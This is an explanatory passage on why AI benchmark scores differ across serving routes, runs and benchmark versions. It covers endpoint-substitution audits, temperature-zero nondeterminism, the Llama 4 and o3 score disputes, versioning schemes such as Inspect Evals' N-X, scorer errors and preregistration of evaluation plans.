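Many of these faults concern delivery, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model reasoned badly. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly but half its replies never arrive, Epoch AI's rule gives it 40%, the same score as a compressed model that really gets 40% right. Readers can use Epoch AI's published data to separate failed requests from wrong answers. Epoch AI used this rule only to compare providers, and it normally removes all such errors before reporting scores on its public results page.

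Epoch AI also saw more trouble with the newer GLM-4.6 than with established models such as Qwen3. Bugs tend to appear at release and go away later, but independent testers want to publish in the first days. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that people who run private tests may use third-party hosts to protect their questions, and that poor hosting could make open models look further behind closed ones than they are. Providers do not always differ this much. Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Artificial Analysis' reference within the margin of error.

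### Treating the serving route as the thing tested

Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) conclude in *IB²* that a score belongs to a served system, not to a model name. They work at Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, and their protocol, also written IBIB (Iterate Business Intelligence Benchmark), comes with a private set of 128 office tasks. They define the system by the model, the serving route, the numerical precision, the reasoning effort, the limits on context, output, images and tool calls, the tool software, the required output format and the harness. They treat two systems as different even if only the serving route differs, and evaluators may not combine their results.

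Before a route receives any task, ten checks with invented material establish whether it can do the work at all. It must accept 13 images in one request, for example, and produce more than 32,768 tokens in one reply. A route that fails gets no score, because a zero would suggest that the model had tried and failed. Stenstrom and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B on three routes, all with 8-bit weights:

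| Route | Score (of 100) | Result of the checks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | 26.12 | Rejected 13 images; its limit was four |
| CoreWeave | 62.25 | Stopped at 32,768 tokens, though it advertised 262,144 |
| "Provider P" | 68.27 | Passed |

Each figure comes from one run, so the six-point gap between CoreWeave and Provider P could partly be noise. The company also completed the full set of checks only after running DeepInfra and CoreWeave. It does not name Provider P because that provider's terms forbid benchmarking. Stenstrom and colleagues admit that this leaves the system incompletely identified by their own definition, and no outsider can reproduce its score.

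The protocol ties each run to a fingerprint of its plan. The plan lists the tasks in order, with a hash of each task and of each request as the provider receives it. It also contains hashes of the task and answer files, the version of the scorer, the system's settings and the harness specification. The software replaces passwords with a placeholder before it computes the fingerprint. An evaluator may add results to a run only if the new plan has exactly the same fingerprint, so even a change that seems harmless prevents it. This is far stricter than Inspect's rule for reusing logs. The fingerprint keeps work done under other conditions out of a run, but it cannot identify repeated runs, because each plan includes the run's own identifier and so two runs with the same settings get different fingerprints.

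The blinding in this protocol applies to decisions about retries. The grader needs no blinding because it is a fixed program that compares answers with a key. A person or program that can see scores might retry only the wrong answers, which can greatly inflate the result. If a model had a 70% chance of answering each question correctly and attempts were independent, retrying each wrong answer once would raise its expected score to 91%.

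To prevent this, the software copies a few permitted fields about each failed response into a new object, such as the task identifier and the type of error. It leaves out the score, the grader's output and the correct answer. A decision table then uses these fields to determine whether to retry. A lost connection leads to up to four more attempts and a malformed answer to one, but the original failure stays in the main score. The software never retries a well-formed wrong answer. However, the harness could resend a request up to three times before it wrote any record, and nobody counted the successful resends for ten of the eleven systems in the study.

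The protocol can record the provider, the stated precision, token counts, the reason a reply ended and any observed limits. On a hosted route, it cannot record the inference engine (the software that runs the model) or its version, the chat template, the tool-call parser, the method used to force output into a required format, how cached results are handled or the hardware type. Stenstrom and colleagues therefore cannot explain why Qwen3.8-27B scored 77.38 on one endpoint and 82.54 on another. Both declared the same precision, but the tool-call parser and the generation of the harness also differed.

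The ten checks have limits too. GLM-5.2 passed them all, and then surrounded 23 otherwise valid answers with prose, which broke the required format.

Kimi K3 ranked eighth of the eleven systems, with a score of 72.99, when failed responses counted, and fourth, with 86.72, when Stenstrom and colleagues left them out. Seven of its 20 failures were transport errors and 13 were malformed answers. A company choosing a service needs the lower score, but the higher one is more useful for studying the model's knowledge.

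### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

The same snapshot on the same route can still give different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. At that setting the software always takes the most probable token, but the probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why.

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. A computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. When Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different results.

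A common explanation for differing outputs is that the many cores of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this for language models, because the calculations that produce an answer almost never depend on which core finishes first. The lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got identical results down to the last bit.

Batching is the main reason the same request can get different answers. A server processes many users' requests together, and the batch size depends on traffic. The software splits up sums differently for small and large batches, so the rounding errors in one person's answer depend on how many other people are using the service. The server would return the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but an evaluator controls only a few of them.

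The errors are tiny and usually harmless, but they can change which token ranks first when two are almost equally probable. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may diverge. This can happen at many points in a long chain of reasoning.

Software can keep the order of additions the same for every batch size, but it then runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for its serving software, SGLang, and cites 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. A laboratory with its own servers can accept the slowdown for an important test. On a hosted endpoint, only the provider can control the order. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence that a provider has replaced a model, and auditors have to compare many answers.

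### Statistical tests of an endpoint

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat the question as a comparison of two samples in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor needs a trusted reference, such as a local copy of the published weights, and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts. The main experiments used 25 fragments from Wikipedia in five languages, which the model had to continue.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the reference and as many from the endpoint, with the same sampling settings.
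3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token.
4. Combine the average counts into one distance: agreement within the reference sample, plus agreement within the endpoint sample, minus twice the agreement between the two.
5. Draw both samples from the reference many times, to learn how large the distance becomes by chance. Flag the endpoint if its distance exceeds all but the largest 5% of these values.

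Suppose two answers from the reference agree at 20 positions on average, and so do two answers from the endpoint. If an answer from the reference and one from the endpoint also agree at 20, the distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 20 = 0. If they agree at only 15, it is 20 + 20 − 2 × 15 = 10. These numbers are invented and the published test rescales the counts, but the principle is the same. The test tolerates random variation because it compares the variation between the samples with the variation within each.

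The 5% is the false alarm rate. The chance of detecting a real difference, called the power, had a median of 77.4% in simulations with compressed and watermarked models. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-made. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It always detected a swap between unrelated models, but detected only about three quarters of swaps between related Llama models.

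Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine companies in the summer of 2024. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as genuine and set the false-alarm rate at 1%. The test flagged 11 endpoints, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Only two of the nine companies disclosed any optimisation that could change the output. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclosed this and stated that no provider saw the results before publication.

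A flag shows that the outputs differ, but the difference may not affect a benchmark score. On a programming test, the distance between two endpoints explained about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. The method can also detect a change over time by using saved answers from the same endpoint as the reference. An evaluator of a closed model could save answers on the day of a run.

Gao and colleagues' test counts many choices by an honest provider as differences, including a default system prompt. Mei and colleagues designed API-TAIL to ignore such choices and catch a provider that secretly sends a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising each answer is to it. For an answer with tokens t = 1, 2, …, the score is

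z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise of the token that appeared (the negative logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the expected surprise under the model at that point, and σₜ² is the variance of the surprise. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor first finds the temperature that brings their sum closest to zero. Answers from another model should still stand out, so the auditor counts the answers with z above 3. The acceptable number comes from local simulations of 16 to 19 honest configurations with various temperatures, penalties and precisions.

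Mei and colleagues tested this on 26 endpoints they judged honest, and on mixtures in which another model wrote 10% of the answers. The table gives the results for 200 requests, with the closest related model as the main substitute.

| Claimed model and answers | Substitutions detected | Highest false-alarm rate on any honest endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 30 tokens | 33% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 400 tokens | 69% | 0.2% |
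| Gemma-4-31B-it, up to 30 tokens | 89% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, up to 400 tokens | 100% | 6.9% |

With long answers from the developer's own platform, the test almost never detected the previous Qwen release, succeeding 7% of the time even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. It flagged the endpoint that adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, although the provider had openly documented the prompt. When Mei and colleagues removed penalties from the list of honest configurations, the false-alarm rate for the model developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9%. The verdict therefore depends on which configurations the auditor counts as honest, much as a fingerprint depends on which fields it includes.

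In their comparison, neither a version of Gao and colleagues' test nor the rank-based uniformity test ever detected the 10% substitution. *DiFR* (2025) describes the rank-based test as drawing one answer from the endpoint and about 100 from a local model, then checking whether the endpoint's answer falls at a random rank among them. These results do not show that either test fails when an endpoint serves the wrong model every time, the case Gao and colleagues mainly studied.

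API-TAIL and the rank-based test need the weights, so they cannot check a reseller of a closed model. Gao and colleagues' test needs only answers from a trusted source, which could be the developer's official API. *KBF* (2026) also uses the official API as its reference, and builds its questions around the boundary of what a model knows. It detected all 155 substitutions it tried and raised no false alarm in 16 controls, though with so few controls a true false-alarm rate as high as 17% would be compatible with the result. The method also assumes that the official API is stable.

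Evaluators who care only about scores can compare accuracy directly, as Artificial Analysis does. In its index, the company rates an endpoint at parity if the result lies within the 95% confidence interval of the reference. But a noisy test makes parity easier to reach, and one of the index's three parts used only 25 questions, each repeated ten times. The company tightened the intervals for that part in November 2026.

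### Llama 4 Maverick and o3

Sometimes the developer itself publishes a score from a different model than the one it releases. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417, then the second highest on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score came from an "experimental chat version", as Meta's announcement stated, but the weights that people could download were different.

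LMArena said that Meta had interpreted its rules in a way it did not expect, and should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed its rules and added the released version, which entered the ranking at around 32nd. A Meta spokesperson said the company experiments with many custom variants and had optimised this one for chat. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality that users reported to providers that were still adjusting their installations. That could account for some bad experiences with the released weights, but the LMArena entry was a separate model under a separate name.

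The case of OpenAI's o3 is less clear. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, when no other model had passed 2%. OpenAI said that it had used aggressive settings for computation, and its chart also showed a lower figure. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%, close to that lower figure. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger internal harness, more computation, or a different set of problems, since the earlier version of FrontierMath had 180 problems and the one Epoch AI used had 290.

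The ARC Prize Foundation had tested o3 on its own reasoning puzzles in December. After the release, it said that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that every released version used less computation than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said the company had optimised the released model for speed, cost and practical use, which could change benchmark results. OpenAI maintained that the released model was much better overall. The fall from 25% to 10% doesn't measure the effect of those changes to the model alone, because the amount of computation also changed, and the harness and the problems may have changed too.

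## Whether the test was the same

A test can change while its name stays the same. Maintainers correct answer keys, raise time limits, rewrite prompts and replace scorers, usually for good reasons. Two runs of the same model may therefore use different questions or rules. FrontierMath, for example, gained problems between the two tests of o3.

### How tests change

In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) list the corrections they made to WorkBench, a set of 690 simulated office tasks for AI agents that they and colleagues published in 2024. Some answer keys were wrong by a day. One prompt always said "more than" although the key sometimes assumed "less than", so agents failed for following the instruction. The scorer compared the file names of saved charts, which include the end date, so it rejected charts that ended a day later but showed the same data. A search tool returned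 at most five results, too few to find out who had the fewest tasks, so Styles and Miller raised the limit to 200.

They then ran GPT-4 on both versions. It completed 49% of the tasks on the old version and 57% on the corrected one, although the corrections affected only about 8% to 14% of tasks, depending on whether one counts scoring changes. The 2024 paper had reported 43% for GPT-4 with an older harness. A reader who compares that figure with Claude Fable 5's 97.7% in 2026 credits the newer model with gains that came from the corrections. The tasks have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen the answers in training.

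Tests can change even if nobody edits them. Terminal-Bench, which gives agents tasks at a computer's command line, relies on outside software that keeps changing after the test's release. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, including faulty instructions and inadequate checks of the agents' work. After the fixes in version 2.1, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports the largest gain for Claude Code running Opus 4.6. The order of the agents barely changed (rank correlation 0.958, where 1 means the same order). Rankings within either version are therefore fairly safe, but an agent tested on 2.1 may look better than one tested on 2.0 only because of the fixes. Version 4.0 recalibrated the limits on time, processors and memory and removed tasks that agents had largely solved. Removing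 those tasks can lower an agent's average score even if the agent is no worse.

If the scorer is a model, its provider can change it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of successive versions of judge models that mark essays. The preregistered hypothesis was that an update would change how severely a judge marks but not how well its marks agree with the reference marks. Severity shifted in all five pairs, but agreement also changed in four, rising in some and falling in others. It rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell by more from 4.5 to 4.6, so a correction based on the first update would have failed after the second. The study reached the judges through a hosted platform, so it cannot separate changes in the models from changes in how the platform ran them.

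### Version numbers for scores

Inspect Evals gives each of its more than 200 tests a version of the form N-X, under rules set out in its *Task Versioning*. N is the comparability version, which maintainers raise for changes such as a bug fix that affects scores, a new scoring rule, a different dataset or a reworded prompt. X is a letter for the test's interface. Maintainers advance it when a previously working command may now fail, for instance because a programmer renamed the parameter "max_toks" to "max_tokens". The two parts change independently and never go back, so 1-C can become 2-C but not 2-A.

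MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine learning competitions, went through two versions in one week of February 2026. Version 3-A dropped a competition on recognising whale calls because its data were no longer available. Version 4-B raised the time limit for each item to six minutes, let users set processing power and memory, and delayed downloading data until it is needed. A model may produce better submissions with more time, so Inspect Evals warns that scores from 3-A and 4-B are not directly comparable. An evaluator who tested GPT-4o on the old version and GPT-5 on the new one could mistake the effect of the longer limit for progress between the models.

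Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* reports that GPT-4o beat the median competitor in 45.5% of competitions on version 3-A and 59.1% on 4-B. The guide attributes the lower score to the shorter limit, but the 13.6-point gap could also be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of over 10 points. A higher N means that a change might affect scores, but evaluators have to measure the size of the effect themselves.

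Inspect Evals offers two ways to restore a fair comparison:

- **Rerun the old models on the new version.** The evaluator pays for a new run of every model in the comparison. Afterwards all results use the corrected test. This fails for any model that its provider has withdrawn.
- **Freeze the old version for new models.** The evaluator installs the older software and tests only the new models on it. If no published package contains the version, the evaluator finds the code change that introduced 4-B and installs the state just before it. The frozen test keeps its known defects, and every later model needs a run on it too.

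Suppose a laboratory has tested 20 models at 3-A and wants to add three. Rerunning the old models at 4-B takes 20 extra runs, once. Freezing the test at 3-A takes three runs, but if the laboratory also wants current scores, it needs three more at 4-B, and each later model will also need two runs. Freezing also depends on the old test still working. Nobody can properly go back to the version before 3-A, because it includes the competition that has disappeared.

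*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends the cheaper approach of running a few anchor systems on both versions, with the same tasks where possible, to link the two sets of scores. Styles and Miller used GPT-4 in this way. The comparison shows roughly how much a revision matters, but it does not provide a conversion formula. An evaluator cannot add the eight points that GPT-4 gained on WorkBench to another model's old score, because that model may have failed different tasks. With only one anchor, an evaluator also can't see how much the effect varies between systems.

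### Why ordinary software versions are not enough

Inspect Evals versions its package as a whole with semantic versioning, the system most software uses, which has three numbers (major, minor and patch). Its *Versioning and Changelog Policy* raises the major number when a test is removed, the minor number when a test is added, and only the patch number when a scorer or the loading of a dataset is fixed. A scorer fix that moves every score on a test may therefore appear as the smallest possible step, say from 1.4.2 to 1.4.3. Adding an unrelated test would look more important, although it affects no existing score. Programmers use semantic versions to judge whether their code will still run, but readers of scores need other information. Individual tests also had labels such as "2.0.1" until February 2026, when Inspect Evals moved them to N-X.

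Other projects use different rules. lm-eval keeps a single version number in each test's settings, and its *Task Configuration Reference* asks authors to raise the number for any breaking change to the settings and to document the change. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, defines each release by a manifest that lists the versions of the tasks, websites, code and operating-system images, together with hashes of the tasks. The maintainers publish corrections as a new release instead of editing an existing one, and they consider results comparable only within the same release. This rule is simple and safe, but after a fix to a single task, no earlier results can be compared with new ones. When version 1.1.0 of *EvEMTBench* (2026), a test for software that protects power grids, changed one way of splitting the data, the unaffected splits and their results kept the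 label 1.0.0. This saves reruns, provided the maintainers judge correctly which results a change affects.

τ²-bench tests customer-service agents on simulated conversations. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found that release 1.0.0 of the benchmark substantively changed the scoring criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The changelog listed the fixes but contained no warning about comparability with earlier scores. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 saved conversations from four older files, 77 verdicts flipped, some to pass and others to fail. The models' scores changed by between −7 and +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

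### METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, changed the tasks and software in its best-known test (METR, 2026). METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of many lengths to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it would succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs for it. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53 others, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest. METR also replaced Vivaria, its own evaluation framework, with Inspect.

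METR reran only 14 of the 33 models that already had estimates. Of the others, some were no longer publicly available, some were too far behind the leading models to affect the trend, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the harness. For two models that were about to become unavailable, METR ran the new tasks on the old framework. So even this well-documented rerun left a set of results produced under different test setups.

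The new estimates mostly stayed within the old confidence intervals, but those for older models tended to fall and those for newer models tended to rise, which makes growth look faster. One version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. For models since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR suspects that the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. Its comparison also uses fewer models under the new version than under the old one.

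METR tested the effect of the framework separately, by running some models on the same tasks in both. For three models it published all four combinations, in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

METR concludes that the framework explains a relatively small share of the changes. That fits the results for o3, whose estimate rose with the new tasks in either framework. But for GPT-4o, switching to Inspect while keeping the old tasks cut the estimate by about a third. METR found that GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates under Vivaria, which it attributes to the harness and prompts there. The confidence intervals are wide, from 48 to 165 minutes for o3 in the original version, so small differences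 in the table mean little.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) presents the update as good practice because METR reported the change and re-evaluated models under the new setup. It also notes that scoring can matter a lot even without a new version. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers rejected some of the model's successes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it keeps up to date, offers both versions side by side. The page also records that METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026, so the January figures above may differ from current ones. An explanatory passage there still gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is close to the old estimate of 138 minutes and far from 214, so a journalist who quoted it could mix the versions without knowing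 it.

### Different scores from the same outputs

Verma's three scoring rules gave different results on the same saved answers, and Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found a similar case with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. lm-eval includes two rules for finding the final answer in a model's text. The strict rule requires a number directly after four hash signs, but Qwen2.5-1.5B often wrote a dollar sign there, as in "#### $18". The strict rule rejected 617 of 1,000 responses, 336 of which another extraction program scored as correct. When Singh changed the rule, accuracy on the same outputs rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

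Singh then changed one setting at a time on 200 GSM8K problems, starting from a setup with the flexible rule, a chat template and three worked examples in the prompt. For comparison, Singh also replaced the model with a compressed copy, and on average 28.7% of the problems switched between right and wrong.

| Setup | Accuracy (%) | Problems that changed between right and wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
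| Reference | 57.5 | – |
| Worked examples as separate turns | 51.5 | 24.0 |
| No chat template | 47.5 | 32.0 |
| No chat template, five worked examples | 49.5 | 30.0 |
| Strict rule on the reference outputs | 12.0 | 45.5 |

Three of these four changes altered more answers than compressing the model did. One of the settings can also change without the evaluator's knowledge, because in the version Singh used, lm-eval splits worked examples into separate turns whenever someone switches on the chat template. Whether a change raises or lowers accuracy depends on the test. On 400 MMLU questions, removing the template raised accuracy from 41.5% to 46.0%. Singh studied one small model and calls the work exploratory, but no statistics are needed to show that the strict rule fails on dollar signs.

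Sometimes the rule has the same name and a different formula. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better:

perplexity = exp(L / N)

L is the total loss, the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the text's tokens. N can be the number of tokens or the number of words. Batzner and colleagues show both for Llama-2-7B on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Dividing by tokens, as the script for a common compression method does, gives a perplexity of 5.47, while dividing the same loss by words, as one of lm-eval's metrics does, gives 8.79. A researcher who took the original model's figure from the script and the compressed model's from lm-eval would see perplexity rise by 61% even if compression had left the loss unchanged.

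No single factor converts one figure into the other, because models split text into tokens differently. The two results for Llama-2-7B imply about 1.28 tokens per word. For OPT-6.7B, Batzner and colleagues report 10.86 and 12.29, which imply about 1.05. The divisor therefore differs between models even when everyone divides by the number of tokens.

When only the scorer has changed, regrading saved outputs can avoid the expense of rerunning old models, but Liu's audit of τ²-bench shows that it can also change rankings and produce wrong scores. For the banking tasks, the maintainers announced that release 1.0.1 would make scores non-comparable, and regrading the saved conversations worked as intended. It still moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. For the telecom tasks, the regrading command identified recordings made without a simulated customer by looking for one agent's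 name. Four files used a closely related agent with another name, so the command rebuilt the simulation without the customer's tools, and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The command printed warnings about individual steps but still reported a score that looked ordinary.

A scorer may also fail to run. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) tested nine models on airline tasks from TAU-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, in two harnesses. TAU-bench scores a conversation only when it formally ends. HAL's general-purpose harness often sent a closing message and stopped without triggering that end, and HAL recorded these attempts as failures. Liu found that the scorer had run on 51% of this harness's conversations and 98% of those from the harness written for this kind of task. When Liu scored the missing conversations on the 41 tasks that involve the database, the general-purpose harness's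 score rose from 30% to 43%, and the 13-point gap between the harnesses disappeared. Much of the gain came from tasks that an agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change, the score rose only from 28% to 33%. HAL's maintainers reproduced the error and now mark the affected scores as lower bounds.

### Matching results item by item

The most direct way to check whether two runs used the same test is to compare them item by item. Batzner and colleagues did this for HELM by running three older open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen HELM tests and comparing the results with the official ones. They matched items by their content hashes and counted how often both runs gave an item the same score. Two runs can get the same score on an item with different answers, since all wrong answers get zero.

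Of the 42 combinations of model and test, 39 could be paired. The other three all came from the product-matching test, where the same recipe and seed had selected different products. To confirm that the cause was the version of pandas, a data-processing library, Batzner and colleagues ran HELM with an older and a newer version. The older version reproduced the official items, and the newer one reproduced the items in their own run. A program that paired items by number would have compared answers to different questions, so its rate of agreement would have been meaningless.

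The largest disagreement among the paired items came from Pythia on a reasoning test. HELM's official records contained only empty answers, which all scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers and a low score above zero. HELM's more detailed files show that the model had responded. Each response began with a line break, and the recipe required the software to stop at a line break, so the software deleted the whole answer. The official run appears to have used Together AI, and the rerun used Hugging Face's software on a local machine. Both runs used the same recipe, but the official zeros don't measure Pythia's reasoning.

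On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the scores agreed for about 92% of pairs with every model. This recipe sets the temperature to 1, so some disagreement is normal. If a run gets an item right with probability p, two independent runs agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Two runs agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong. If the probability of a correct answer, p, is 0.04 for every item, the expected agreement is about 92%. Agreement of 92% can therefore come from a model that is nearly always wrong, and it is not evidence of a stable ability. If p varies between items around the same mean, the expected agreement rises by twice the variance of p, since the model tends to get easy items right both times and hard ones wrong both times. The formula only approximates this case, because the official records kept one answer per question although the recipe asked for five, and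 the rerun kept all five. Smaller disagreements remained on other tests, mostly for Pythia, and Batzner and colleagues could not determine their cause.

Robot simulations have a similar numbering problem. A common design runs two control programs on the same series of episodes and compares them pair by pair, which assumes that episode 5 starts from the same arrangement of objects for both. Islam (2026), in *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested this assumption in LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics software. The simulator ran episodes in four parallel slots and started a new one whenever one finished. Two slots had short episodes and two had long ones. The next group should have started from states 4, 5, 6 and 7, but it started from 20, 5, 22 and 7. These numbers are consistent with a counter that advances by four at each restart, with five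 restarts in the short slots and one in the long ones. A program that fails or succeeds quickly can therefore get different starting states from a slower one under the same episode numbers.

When all episodes in a job had the same length, the problem disappeared, and 160 pairs of episodes matched on both the state number and a fingerprint of the scene. In a different mode, the starting states depended on how many episodes ran at once. When episodes ran one at a time, they all started from state 0.

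Islam illustrates the effect of incorrect pairing with invented results for 40 pairs. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the pairs in which exactly one program succeeds. With correct pairing, one program wins eight of these pairs and the other wins two, giving a p-value of 0.109, which is too high to show a difference. Pairing by episode number instead gives one program all 16 such pairs and a p-value of about 0.00003.

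Islam's checker compares the recorded starting states before anyone computes statistics. It also compares scene fingerprints, which are made from the starting state, the robot's position and the first camera image, if both logs contain them. It then checks that the states do not depend on the number of parallel episodes, that every record names the execution mode, and that no required field is missing. If the data for a check are missing, it marks the check as "skipped" instead of "passed". Islam used scripted controllers instead of trained models, so the experiments show that mismatched starting states can occur, but not how often they have affected published comparisons of robots.

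## Fixing the protocol before the run

Two published runs can match in model, test and settings even though one evaluator tried a single prompt and the other tried thirty and kept the best, because the log of the published run doesn't show the other 29. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) measured how much such choices can matter by testing language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence a later estimate. The experiment covered 2,430 combinations of model family, system prompt, question, treatment of outliers and other settings. Some combinations gave strong anchoring, some none, and some the reverse, so a researcher who chose among them afterwards could have reported any of the three.

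Preregistration limits this freedom. The evaluator stores the planned protocol with a trustworthy date before seeing any results, so readers can compare the plan with the report. Medicine adopted the practice first, because drug developers had an incentive to hide trials that went badly. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now holds more than half a million entries. Psychologists followed after a large project in 2015 repeated published experiments and found significant results in only 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the originals.

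In machine learning, Hofman and colleagues proposed preregistration for predictive modelling in 2023, and Paskov and colleagues recommended it in 2025 as the gold standard for evaluations of general-purpose AI. In *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues complain that such recommendations give few details of how to preregister. Vaccaro reports that preregistered studies of people tend to find smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Researchers choose whether to preregister, so this comparison doesn't prove that preregistration caused the difference.

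### What a plan has to settle

A plan is checkable if a stranger with the plan and the logs can tell whether each trial followed it. In the invented example below, an evaluator wants to know whether model B solves more command-line tasks than model A.

| Element | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the same harness, B solves a larger share of the tasks than A |
| Systems | Dated snapshots of A and B through their developers' own APIs; fixed harness version; high reasoning effort; full prompts attached |
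| Items | 80 tasks, listed with a hash of each |
| Trials | 5 per task and model, 800 in all |
| Budget | 2 million tokens or 3 hours per trial; reaching either limit is a failure |
| Retries | Up to 2, only after an API or container error; if these fail too, the trial is a failure; all attempts stay in the logs |
| Exclusions | Drop a task for both models if its reference solution fails the scorer on the day of the run |
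| Scorer | Each task's test script, at a fixed version |
| Analysis | Average the five trials per task, subtract A from B, average over tasks; 95% interval from resampling tasks |
| Decision | The claim holds if the whole interval lies above zero |
| Stopping | After 800 trials, with no scores computed earlier; if money runs out, use only complete rounds of one trial per task and model |

The evaluator can check this plan before running it. Suppose the gap between the models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 40 points. The average over 80 tasks then has a standard error of 40/√80 ≈ 4.5 points, and the interval extends about 9 points on either side. If B is really 9 points better, the interval will exclude zero only about half the time. To detect smaller gaps, the evaluator needs more tasks, since more trials per task would reduce only the variation from randomness in the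 answers.

The stopping rule keeps repeated testing from raising the false positive rate. If two models are equally good, a test at the 5% level wrongly finds a difference one time in twenty. If the evaluator runs the test after each of five equal batches and stops at the first positive result, the error rate rises to about 14%. The rule about complete rounds keeps an early stop from giving one model more trials or a different mix of tasks.

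How failures are handled matters as much as the number of trials. In Stenstrom and colleagues' study, Kimi K3 ranked eighth or fourth depending on whether failed responses counted, so anyone who chooses that rule after the run also chooses the rank. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) give an exact rule for tasks in which a model assigns labels. They count an output as invalid if the software cannot read it as a single permitted label. They rerun an invalid output once with the same settings and drop it if it is still invalid, and they discard a model's results if more than half of its outputs are invalid. Dropping failures would suit the agent test less well, because a user gets nothing from an agent that returns no result.

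Under Vaccaro's template, evaluators specify the system in more detail than many published reports do. They give the exact model version, plus the API version and date of access for a hosted model, or the checkpoint hash and quantisation for open weights. They copy prompts word for word, since a paraphrase can hide a change that affects the answers. If a model acts as judge, the plan also needs its version and prompt, and a procedure for when it refuses to give a mark.

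Researchers filling in the template also describe their pilot testing, including how many prompts they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Trying fifteen prompts before registering one is legitimate, but readers should know about it, because the researchers may have chosen the prompt that produced the pattern they expected.

A plan can also specify what to do if part of it is not carried out. In *Auditing the Audit* (2026), a study of methods for checking benchmarks, the researchers planned a human audit and committed in advance to a fallback. When they cut the audit, they gave the metric a more modest name and withdrew the claims that depended on the audit.

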